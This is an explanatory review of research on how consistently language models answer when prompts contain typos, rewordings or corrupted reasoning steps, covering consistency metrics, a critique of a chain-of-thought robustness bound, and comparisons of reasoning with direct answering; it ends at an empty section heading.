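Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA. The others were BoolQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and RewardBench, which asks which of two replies is better. The study posed each question in 24 configurations, combining two wordings of the instruction, two or four solved examples, two temperatures (0.2 and 0.6) and three noise settings (no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and random characters around the prompt). The prompts asked for only the final answer. The study's main robustness measure, output consistency, is an all-agree score, meaning the share of questions on which all 24 answers match.

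Accuracy and consistency rose together across the 54 combinations of model and dataset. A straight line fitted to them explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Its slope was 1.05, so 10 points more accuracy typically came with about 10 points more consistency. On IMDB, the models' accuracy was 95% to 97%, but their consistency was 81% to 94%, meaning every model changed its answer on at least 6 reviews in 100.

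The team found a similar pattern in published results from ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets with questions about tables. ToRR mostly requires the model to write an answer instead of choosing one, and it defines robustness as 1 minus the average gap between a question's best and worst scores. On WikiTableQuestions, most models scored between 80% and 90%, with robustness of roughly 75%. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, a typical score was 40%, with robustness of 50%. Across datasets, the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91.

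These correlations mainly reflect differences between easy and hard datasets. In the six-dataset experiment, about 87% of the variance in accuracy is between datasets and 13% is between models on the same dataset, calculated from the accuracies the study lists. A high overall correlation therefore supports the claim that models answer easy tasks more consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on one dataset will also be the more consistent.

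In ToRR's results, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 across the 14 models listed for WikiTableQuestions, but about −0.1 across the same models on FinQA. Most of the difference is due to Llama 3.1-8B, which has the lowest accuracy on FinQA (4%) and the highest robustness (0.63). Without it, the FinQA correlation is about 0.6.

### What the random baseline assumes

High accuracy produces some consistency automatically, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline. It assumes that a model with accuracy A has the same chance, A, of answering any question correctly in any configuration, independently of the others. The chance of 24 correct answers to one question is then

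baseline = A<sup>24</sup>

The baseline is 48% at 97% accuracy and less than 1% at 80% accuracy. The models beat it by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ. The team concludes that the models' consistency goes well beyond what high accuracy alone would produce.

However, the baseline is easy to beat because it treats every question as equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its consistency is at least 80%, and 100% if it also repeats its wrong answers, compared with a baseline of under 1%. A model can beat the baseline even if its answers to the difficult questions vary. For example, it could always get 70 easy questions right and answer the other 30 at random, with a one-in-three chance of being right in each configuration. Its accuracy would also be 80%, and its consistency would be about 70%.

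Without the assumption of equal difficulty, accuracy says surprisingly little about consistency. Every question with inconsistent answers must include at least one wrong answer, so with 24 configurations,

consistency ≥ 1 − 24 × (1 − A)

| Accuracy | Random baseline | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 76% | 100% |
| 97% | 48% | 28% | 100% |
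| 94% | 23% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

Near-perfect accuracy guarantees high consistency, which supports the argument that measuring robustness adds little on tasks that models have mastered. But at 94% accuracy, any level of consistency is possible, depending on whether the errors fall on a few questions or are scattered over many.

A better baseline would be the model's consistency over 24 runs of an unchanged prompt, because it would reflect each question's real difficulty. The study didn't include such runs. Both of its temperatures are above 0, so its configurations mix prompt changes with random variation, and some of the inconsistency would probably have occurred without any perturbation.

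Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also conclude that the perturbations act as arbitrary noise, since none of the four settings had much effect on accuracy. The largest effect, from the noise setting on RewardBench, explained only 0.5% of the variance in scores. But this analysis tests average effects, in which breaks and repairs cancel out.

### Models with the same accuracy

The clearest evidence that robustness is separate from accuracy comes from models that are about equally accurate but not equally consistent. In the study's own results, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate on BoolQ, one point apart, but the larger model changed its answer on 22 of 100 questions and the smaller on 44. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain this difference. However, the smaller model may vary more from run to run even when the prompt stays the same, which is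 a different weakness from sensitivity to the prompt.

A less accurate model can be more consistent. On BoolQ, Llama-4-Scout had an accuracy of 88% and a consistency of about 75%, which is 70 points above its random baseline for consistency. It was 6 points less accurate than gpt-oss-20b but 19 points more consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that models can differ in inherent robustness, but consider these differences modest compared with the effect of the task.

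Faghih and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, which removes most random variation and makes their results a useful check. The table pairs models with nearly equal accuracy on the original questions and shows how often each answered correctly under every wording.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 70.0% |
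| GSM8K | GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 66.9% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 14B (reasoning on) | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen-3 1.7B | 80.7% | 52.6% |

The gap on GSM8K is small enough to be chance. The gap on TruthfulQA is suggestive, but the two models' figures come from different subsets of the questions. Only the 23-point gap on MATH-500 is too large to dismiss this way. Oddly, Qwen-3 8B was less accurate on the original problems than the smaller Qwen-3 4B, which scored 90.5%. Something unrelated to mathematical ability, such as replies being cut short, may have made the 8B model fail the same problems every time. Even then, accuracy alone would not have shown how the errors were distributed.

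Faghih and colleagues found that, across all 13 models, stronger models generally did better on the stricter measure too. This follows partly from how the measures are defined, because a model can't be right under every wording more often than it is right under the original one. The two measures differed most for models with middling accuracy.

Brittlebench's strongest evidence that robustness is separate from accuracy comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B, which started at almost the same accuracy. With the worst padding, Qwen lost nearly nine times as many points as Claude, although grading errors may account for part of Qwen's loss.

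For AI agents, the answer may depend on which kind of reliability a tester measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that robustness generally improved with model size, while consistency often got worse. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

### Why weak models sometimes look robust

Ackerman and colleagues found that some of the least accurate models changed least on PopQA, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found low consistency wherever accuracy was low. One reason for the difference is that Ackerman and colleagues' score is based on correctness, so it ignores a switch from one wrong answer to another, which output consistency counts as a change.

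The scoring rule is probably not the whole explanation. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also calculated the performance drop rate for each question, which uses only the marks, and GPQA was still the least robust dataset and IMDB the most. (The paper prints the ratio in the formula upside down, presumably by mistake.)

The type of question may account for the rest. GPQA questions have four options, so lucky guesses can change whether a weak model's answers are marked correct. This rarely happens on PopQA, which requires a name. FinQA also requires the model to produce an answer, and ToRR's robustness measure is based on scores. That would explain how Llama 3.1-8B could come last in accuracy and first in robustness on FinQA.

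A weak model can look robust under an output-based score too, if it repeats the same wrong answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models the original and five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how often a model chose the same option all six times. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models. Across all the models, consistency was high at both ends of the accuracy scale and lower in the middle.

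Some models on the left side of the U seem to behave like the method that always answers B. Six of them, including Falcon-7B-instruct and two BLOOM models, have almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%. This would happen if all six always chose the same option number, perhaps 1, which the prompt uses as its example reply. The lowest accuracy of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' nine models on any dataset was 34%, so their data may cover only the right side of the U, where accuracy and consistency rise together.

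### Stability inside the model

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for instability that may not be visible in the answers. They recorded the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes to represent the prompt, just before it began its answer, and measured how far these moved when the prompt changed. Their test set has 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, each with paraphrases, changes of format, added context and translations. Translation and added context are larger changes than a typo, so the results concern more than robustness to small changes.

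The main score, latent state stability (LSS), is

LSS = 1 / (1 + D)

where D is the distance that an item's representation moves, divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. Before measuring D, the team removes any shift that a type of change causes in all items alike, such as a general effect of switching to French. An LSS of 1 means that the representation didn't move. An LSS of 0.5 means that it moved as far as the typical distance between two different facts, for example the native languages of two different people.

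Stability did not improve consistently with size or accuracy across 16 models from four families. The Llama models became more accurate and more stable at each step from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the largest Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models were less stable than the next size down.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average LSS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4% | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% | 0.480 |
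| OLMo-2-13B | 70.9% | 0.606 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 75.5% | 0.532 |
| Llama3-8B | 56.5% | 0.646 |
| Llama3-70B | 77.8% | 0.666 |

Across all 16 models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.05. Wrong knowledge can also be stable. Gemma-3-1B solved 2% of the mathematics problems but had a higher LSS on them than Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 76%.

Within a single model, stability was more informative because it helped predict which correct answers would stay correct when the prompt changed. Shi and colleagues took the items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form and tested them with a kind of change they had not used to calculate LSS. The model answered 83.8% of the high-stability items correctly and 66.3% of the low-stability ones. However, adding LSS and a related score to a failure predictor that already used the model's outputs raised its AUC only slightly, from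 0.715 to 0.733.

The comparisons between models are less secure because they depend on how the team processes the representations. Without the division by the typical distance between items, the model ranking has a correlation of only 0.23 with the original. With raw representations that haven't been converted to a common form, the correlation is 0.47. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that individual correct answers differ in stability than that models do.

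### Comparing methods of unequal accuracy

A more accurate prompting method will often have a higher consistency score because more of the questions are easy for it. If method B beats method A by 10 points in both accuracy and consistency, the consistency lead may add no information. The line fitted by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict a consistency lead of about that size, but it describes differences between models and tasks, and we can't assume it also holds between prompting methods. The study asked only for final answers, so it offers no direct evidence about chain-of-thought prompting.

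Comparing each method with its own repeated runs is more informative. For example, a tester could run each of 100 questions ten times unchanged and once in each of ten perturbed versions.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged questions | 80% | 90% |
| Same answer in all ten unchanged runs | 70% | 82% |
| Same answer under all ten perturbed variants | 66% | 70% |
| Consistency lost to the perturbations | 4 points | 12 points |

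Method B is more accurate and gives more consistent answers under perturbation, but the perturbations affect it three times as much. The all-agree scores are comparable only if the number of runs on the unchanged input equals the number of variants. Method B may still be the better choice for users, depending on how many of its answers remain correct under perturbation.

A tester can also match questions by difficulty, grouping them by each method's success rate on the unchanged prompt. For example, the tester could compare how A and B do under perturbation on the questions that each gets right about 80% of the time. Grouping and scoring should use separate runs, so that a drop after lucky answers isn't mistaken for an effect of the perturbation.

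The questions in each group may differ between the methods, so it also helps to report results on the questions that fall into the same group for both. Questions that both methods almost always get right will show little difference in robustness, so a test made up mostly of them could make two quite different methods look equally robust.

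## How does an input change affect the reasoning in a chain of thought?

Suppose a typo in the apple problem leads a model to start its reasoning with 13 apples left after lunch instead of 3. A longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to reread the question and notice the mistake, but also more steps in which to use the wrong number or make new errors. Longer reasoning could therefore make answers either more or less robust.

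Both can be right, depending on how the chain starts. In an invented example, each step spoils a correct chain 5% of the time and repairs a wrong one 20% of the time. Over many steps, the share of wrong chains approaches 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. Ten steps would cut that share from 100% to about 25% if a typo made every chain wrong at the outset, but raise it from 0% to about 19% if every chain started correctly.

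### Reasoning as a repeated calculation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tried to settle the question mathematically. They treat a chain of thought as a single calculation, f, that the model repeats at every step. The question is a list of numbers, x, and the model's internal state after step k is another list, h<sub>k</sub>. Each step combines the previous state with the question:

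h<sub>k</sub> = f(h<sub>k−1</sub>, x), starting from h<sub>0</sub> = 0

The question is an input to every step because a model can always access its prompt. A perturbation δ changes the question from x to x + δ, and ε<sub>k</sub> is the resulting difference in the model's state after step k. Double bars, as in ‖δ‖, stand for the size of a difference.

The proof needs a limit on how fast differences can grow. Wang and colleagues assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which here means that two constants, γ and C, satisfy

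‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

for any two states and any two questions. In plain words, a small difference going into a step can't produce an arbitrarily large one coming out. With γ = 0.8 and C = 1, for example, if two states are 2 apart and the questions are 0.5 apart, the next states can be at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1 apart.

Applying this limit to the original and perturbed questions gives

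‖ε<sub>k</sub>‖ ≤ γ‖ε<sub>k−1</sub>‖ + C‖δ‖

If γ is below 1, each step shrinks the difference left over from the previous step. But each step also uses the perturbed question again, which can add a new difference of up to C‖δ‖. Theorem 1 combines the effects of all K steps:

‖ε<sub>K</sub>‖ ≤ [Aγ<sup>K</sup> + C(1 − γ<sup>K</sup>) / (1 − γ)] × ‖δ‖

A is the largest possible ratio of ‖ε<sub>1</sub>‖, the difference after the first step, to ‖δ‖. The first term is the initial disturbance, which fades as K grows, and the second is the error that accumulates from using the perturbed question repeatedly. As K grows, the expression in square brackets approaches C / (1 − γ), which is 5 in the example, so adding steps cannot reduce the bound to zero.

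### Does longer reasoning lower the bound?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the bound falls as the number of steps increases, so longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation. Rearranging the expression in brackets shows when this is true:

C / (1 − γ) + γ<sup>K</sup> × [A − C / (1 − γ)]

γ<sup>K</sup> shrinks with every step, so the bound moves towards C / (1 − γ). It falls only if A is greater than this limit.

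The paper's definitions rule this out. The state before the first step is 0 for both versions of the question, so the inputs to that step differ only by δ. The Lipschitz assumption then gives ‖ε<sub>1</sub>‖ ≤ C‖δ‖, so A is at most C. Since C / (1 − γ) is greater than C whenever γ is between 0 and 1, the bound rises with each step. The table shows both cases for γ = 0.8 and C = 1, in multiples of ‖δ‖.

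| Steps (K) | Bound if A = 1 | Bound if A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Only the middle column is consistent with the definition of A, because A can't exceed C.

The problem comes from a substitution in the appendix. The proof correctly derives a bound that begins with γ<sup>K</sup>‖ε<sub>0</sub>‖, where ε<sub>0</sub> is the difference before the first step. The next line replaces ε<sub>0</sub> with ε<sub>1</sub> and leaves the rest unchanged. Theorem 1 is still true, because ε<sub>0</sub> is zero and a larger value only loosens the bound. But the fading term comes entirely from the substitution. Without the substitution, the bound is C(1 − γ<sup>K</sup>) / (1 − γ), which rises from 1 to 4.5 over ten steps in the example.

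The claim could hold under a different starting condition. Two later theorems, which apply the result to simplified versions of the attention mechanism in language models, define A from an initial difference e<sub>0</sub> instead of from the first step. If a model built a representation of the whole question before it began to reason, a typo could badly distort that representation, and the reasoning could then correct it. A could then exceed C / (1 − γ), in which case more steps would lower the bound. This is plausible, but it conflicts with the paper's starting state of 0, and the paper doesn't show that the initial difference is large enough.

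### A bound is not a measurement

The rising bound doesn't prove that longer reasoning is harmful either, because an upper bound only limits how large a perturbation's effect can be. For example, two toy models could each have a single number h as their state, with one calculating 0.8h + x at each step and the other −0.8h + x. Both have γ = 0.8 and C = 1, so Theorem 1 gives them the same bound. If x changes by 1, each model's state changes by 1 after the first step. After ten steps, the change is 4.5 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

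For the same reason, the limit of C / (1 − γ) doesn't prove that some effect always remains. Wang and colleagues also calculate how large a perturbation a model can tolerate. If the answer stays the same as long as the state moves by no more than R, then any perturbation with

‖δ‖ ≤ R(1 − γ) / C

is safe, however long the chain. They infer that no amount of reasoning can undo a larger perturbation, but the formula shows only that the guarantee stops there.

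The assumption that γ is below 1 also has weak support. Wang and colleagues estimated γ by treating the inequality in Theorem 1 as an equation and fitting it to their data. All 12 estimates were below 1, but estimates for the same model varied widely. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, had a γ of 0.476 on MATH and 0.014 on GPQA. In the theorem, γ is a fixed property of the model that covers the worst case, so it can't depend on the dataset. The fitted values describe typical behaviour instead, and they assume an equality that may not hold.

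A small change to the input may not produce a small change in a written chain of thought. The model has to choose each word, and a tiny shift in probabilities can change "add" to "subtract" when the two are nearly tied. The next step then starts from a very different text.

### What happened in the experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were ordinary models, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The others were Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, and Llama-R1-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each combination of model and dataset had between 11 and 29 prompts, and the models answered each question once per prompt at temperature 0. The table gives average accuracy, followed by the normalized entropy of the answers, where 0 means every prompt led to the same answer.

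| Model | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 14.2%, 0.475 | 11.2%, 0.622 | 17.5%, 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.8%, 0.366 | 41.0%, 0.350 | 26.6%, 0.467 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 64.8%, 0.158 | 44.8%, 0.292 | 28.5%, 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2%, 0.097 | 46.9%, 0.162 | 37.3%, 0.214 |

The two reasoning models gave the most consistent answers on every dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their longer chains. The best evidence comes from comparing Llama 3.1-8B with Llama-R1-8B, which share a base model. But Llama-R1-8B was also more accurate, especially on MATH, and more accurate models tend to be more consistent anyway.

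The entropy figures are hard to compare between datasets because the team divided by the logarithm of the number of prompts rather than the number of options. For Llama 3.1-8B on GPQA, with 20 prompts and four options, an even split between the four letters gives the maximum entropy of 0.463. The reported average is 0.467, so some replies must have contained something else. Part of the measured instability therefore comes from the format of the replies.

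The team used an automatic tool to count the steps in each chain and study the effect of length. Entropy generally fell as the number of steps rose from one to eight. The exception was one-step chains, which had fairly low entropy, probably because the models used them for very easy questions. Accuracy didn't necessarily improve with length, since harder questions often need more steps.

In a second test, the researchers told the models to reason in exactly K steps, with K ranging from 1 to 16. The models didn't always follow the instruction, so the analysis used the number of steps they wrote. Entropy fell at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if extra reasoning removes some but not all of the effect of a new prompt. However, the main plots combine all four models. If the reasoning models wrote most of the long chains, entropy would fall with length even if extra steps made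 no difference within any one model.

The choice of prompts is another limitation. The team took them from three programs that rewrite instructions to improve accuracy, and kept every version the programs produced. These rewrites may add advice or change the answer format, so they aren't a graded series of typos or paraphrases. They also change only the instruction, not the question.

For each question, the team measured perturbation size as the average distance of the prompts' embeddings from their mean. This distance had a correlation of 0.62 with entropy, so more varied prompts tended to lead to more varied answers. But the distance doesn't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a helpful hint.

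### Completing a damaged solution

Other researchers have tested the two intuitions by changing the reasoning instead of the question. They give the model a partial solution that contains an error and have it continue from there.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, ranging from Ministral 3B to large commercial models such as GPT-5.2. They gave each model the first few steps of the reference solution to GSM8K problems, once correct and once corrupted. They tested each of the five kinds of corruption on 100 problems. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

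| Corruption | Example | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Changed units | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False claim | "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4" | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Skipped steps | jumps to "Therefore, the answer is" | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Extra steps | adds a character's year of birth | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

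Wrong arithmetic reduced accuracy the most, mainly in small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained a point. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that a tenfold increase in model size raises the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when the arithmetic is wrong by about 0.19. The estimate is rough because they had to guess the sizes of the commercial models. With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points between strong models may be due to chance.

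In one problem, the correct solution reaches 42 + 14 = 56 buttons, and the last step is to give away half. The corrupted version has 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27, although the correct answer is 28. The error shrank from 2 to 1, as it would in Wang and colleagues' model with γ = 0.5, but the answer was still wrong. A shrinking error helps only if it becomes too small to change the answer.

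Gemini 3 Flash recovered from a similar error. The partial solution had 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini recalculated the amount from the question, used 33 instead, and called the 89 a typo. Mistral Large also recalculated the amount and got the right answer, but never identified the error.

Some errors had less direct effects. In a problem about doing five more squats each day, the partial solution was correct but ended with a false claim that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the question so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45 without using the false equation.

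Two of the five results need particular caution. Changing the units keeps the quantity correct, and some questions don't specify a unit, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer given in seconds. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge this ambiguity. The extra-steps test may be too easy, because the padded solution in their example still contains the final answer and the model only has to copy it.

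### Interrupting a reasoning model

Reasoning models recover much more reliably, at least on problems they can already solve. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each model's own chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

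- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- an incorrect step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic

The model then continued from the altered chain eight times. The main score is the share of problems where at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

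Most models scored close to 100% for most changes. Early interruptions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five incorrect steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning.

Scores depended far more on which model continued the chain than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B continued chains started by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 97.1%, compared with 99.3% on its own chains. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's chains, it scored 67.1%, barely above the 65.3% it scored on its own chains.

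Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After a paragraph about the American Civil War, for example, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", stated that its problem was about a two-digit number, and went back to solving the problem. An automatic classifier labeled about 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains as expressing doubt. That share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

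Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced doubt. It removed many of the hesitations from the existing chain, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Of the seven changes, it also lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it was meant to preserve the content. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important recovery mechanism.

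The evidence that the loss of doubt caused the fall is suggestive but mixed. Doubt was only slightly more common in chains that ended correctly. The paraphrase also rewrote the entire chain, whereas the other changes affected one step, so other effects of the rewriting could explain the fall.

A more direct test added the word "Wait" after each change. On the logic problems, when the change came 10% of the way through the reasoning, this raised the score by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening, 3.0 points after a paraphrase, and about 1 point after an incorrect step. A prompt to reconsider therefore helps mainly when the reasoning has gone off topic, and much less when it contains a plausible error.

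Recovery also takes extra reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the chain for six of the nine models, not counting the inserted text. An incorrect step lengthened the chain by 9% to 32% for eight models. The ninth, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so fixing errors can't explain its extra length. Paraphrasing, however, shortened the chains of seven models by 22% to 62%.

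Accuracy alone doesn't measure how much extra text a model writes to recover from an input change. If a tester limits the length of replies, a model that would have recovered may run out of space, and the result will look like a failure to recover.

### When errors spread

The high recovery rates depend partly on the choice of problems, because von Recum and colleagues kept only those that every model had solved. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that errors spread much more often on harder tasks. They also started from chains that led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then followed the error to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

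| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first two are ordinary models and the third is a reasoning model. On GSM8K, Gemma usually ignored the altered step and continued correctly without mentioning it. When Jia and Mu made the same kind of numerical change in a harder set of arithmetic problems, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time. The size of the numerical change made little difference.

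The reasoning model followed far fewer errors than the two ordinary models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but slightly more than Gemma on GSM8K. Jia and Mu used only the reasoning model's longer chains, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with the others. The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high because the automatic grading sometimes marked correct answers wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, human annotators found that errors had spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The human figure was still higher than those for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

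Jia and Mu also offer some evidence that errors spread more often, rather than being corrected more often, when more steps remain. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the chain, but 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through. It followed about 20% when one or two steps remained, compared with 41% when nine or more remained. Harder tasks could account for some of this, because they tend to need longer chains.

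The effect of an error depends on the experimental set-up as well as the task. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B followed only 12.4% of errors in Jia and Mu's study, but wrong arithmetic lowered its accuracy by 35 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's. One likely reason is that Jia and Mu altered the model's own chain of thought, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal gave the model the start of somebody else's solution and asked it to complete it. A model may be less likely to correct errors in work that the user has provided.

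### A damaged step and a damaged question

None of these three studies directly measures robustness to a changed question, because all of them left the question intact. The model could always go back to it, as Gemini did when it recalculated the amount of money. If the typo had been in the question, recalculating could have produced the same error.

In Wang and colleagues' formula, an altered step and a perturbed question also have different effects. An altered step changes the state h once but does not change the question x, so the term C‖δ‖ disappears. With γ = 0.8, ten more steps would shrink the difference in h to at most 11% of its original size, and it would eventually vanish. A perturbed question enters the calculation at every step. A model could therefore recover well from bad steps and still be sensitive to typos.

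The studies also begin after an error has entered the reasoning, whereas a typo in a question may never cause one. If we leave aside other mistakes, the share of questions that go wrong is

share with an error in the reasoning × share of those errors that the model fails to fix

Suppose typos cause errors in 10% of one model's chains and the model fixes half of them, so it gets 5% of the questions wrong. A second model that makes such errors in 40% of its chains and fixes three quarters of them gets 10% wrong. The second model is better at recovering from errors but less robust to typos. Experiments that insert an error measure only how often a model recovers, and only from errors the researchers chose, such as a false equation or a paragraph from an encyclopedia. A model that misreads a typo may instead write a chain with no visible mistake, because every step follows from the misread question.

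To measure both factors, a tester could add typos to the question, let the model write its own chain, and mark the first step that conflicts with the original question. The first factor is the share of chains with such a step, and the second is the share of those chains that end in a wrong answer. The tester would also need to run the original question several times, because some chains go wrong without any typo.

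## Is chain-of-thought prompting more robust than asking for the answer directly?

Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor asking for the answer directly was consistently more robust in the available tests. Reasoning before answering slightly reduced the harm from damaged wording in one leading model and increased it in another. In programming tasks, the better method depended on the kind of perturbation. The most useful comparison is between one model's final answers to the same perturbed questions with and without reasoning. It reflects both how often a perturbation misleads the model and how often the model recovers, whereas experiments that corrupt a reasoning step do not capture both.

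### How the score can decide the winner

Chain-of-thought prompting and asking for the answer directly often differ in accuracy even on clean questions. In this invented example, each method answers 100 clean questions and the same 100 questions with typos.

| | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean questions | 50 | 90 |
| Right on perturbed questions | 45 | 83 |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 7 points |
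| Performance drop rate | 10% | 7.8% |
| Increase in number of errors | 10% | 70% |

Direct prompting has the smaller accuracy drop and the smaller increase in errors, while chain-of-thought prompting has the lower performance drop rate. If chain-of-thought prompting correctly answers all 45 of the perturbed questions that direct prompting does, plus 38 more, then direct prompting does no better on any perturbed question despite its smaller accuracy drop. In that case, chain-of-thought prompting is the better choice for a user who makes typos.

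These scores are more likely to agree when both methods have nearly the same clean accuracy, as in the next two tests.

### Opposite results from two leading models

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting on Brittlebench's six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the three word-level perturbations with the largest effects: typos, deleted function words, and extra spaces between words. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, with its reasoning setting at "none" and at "high". They changed one character in 10% of the words. Their four benchmarks covered reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning, choosing how a passage continues, and school mathematics.

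| Model and perturbation | Reasoning | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, three word-level changes | no | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.79 points | 3.0% |
| | yes | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.38 points | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4, neighbouring-key typos | no | 90.8% | 81.5% | 9.3 points | 10.2% |
| | yes | 90.5% | 75.8% | 14.7 points | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4, swapped letters | no | 90.8% | 85.8% | 5.0 points | 5.5% |
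| | yes | 90.5% | 81.8% | 8.7 points | 9.6% |

Reasoning reduced Claude's drop by 0.41 points, from 2.79 to 2.38. Romanou and colleagues call this a 17% reduction, but it is about 15% of the original drop. (Dividing by the smaller drop gives 17%.) The effect is statistically significant, but it amounts to only about one extra correct answer per 250 perturbed questions.

For GPT-5.4, the effect was larger and in the opposite direction. Reasoning barely changed its accuracy on clean inputs but made the accuracy drop from neighbouring-key typos about 1.6 times as large and the drop from swapped letters about 1.7 times as large.

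The studies differ in too many ways to show why their results conflict. One changed the prompt and the other changed a built-in setting, and they used different questions, perturbations and grading. The results therefore don't establish that reasoning generally protects Claude models or harms GPT models.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also report that neither chain-of-thought prompting nor spell-checking consistently restored accuracy lost to typos. They argue that a typo changes both the pieces of text the model reads and how the model distributes its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the text it draws on. They gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems containing typos and restored parts of its internal processing from the clean versions. Restoring the representations of the words recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both the representations and the attention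 recovered 71%. Restoring attention alone made accuracy worse. This could explain why reasoning about a misread question often fails to correct the misreading, but the experiment didn't compare answers with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can also lower accuracy on tasks that depend on individual characters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of such tasks, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on when the prompt contained one solved example. This result may not apply to questions with typos, where the model only has to recognize the intended words.

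### What Claude's improvement consists of

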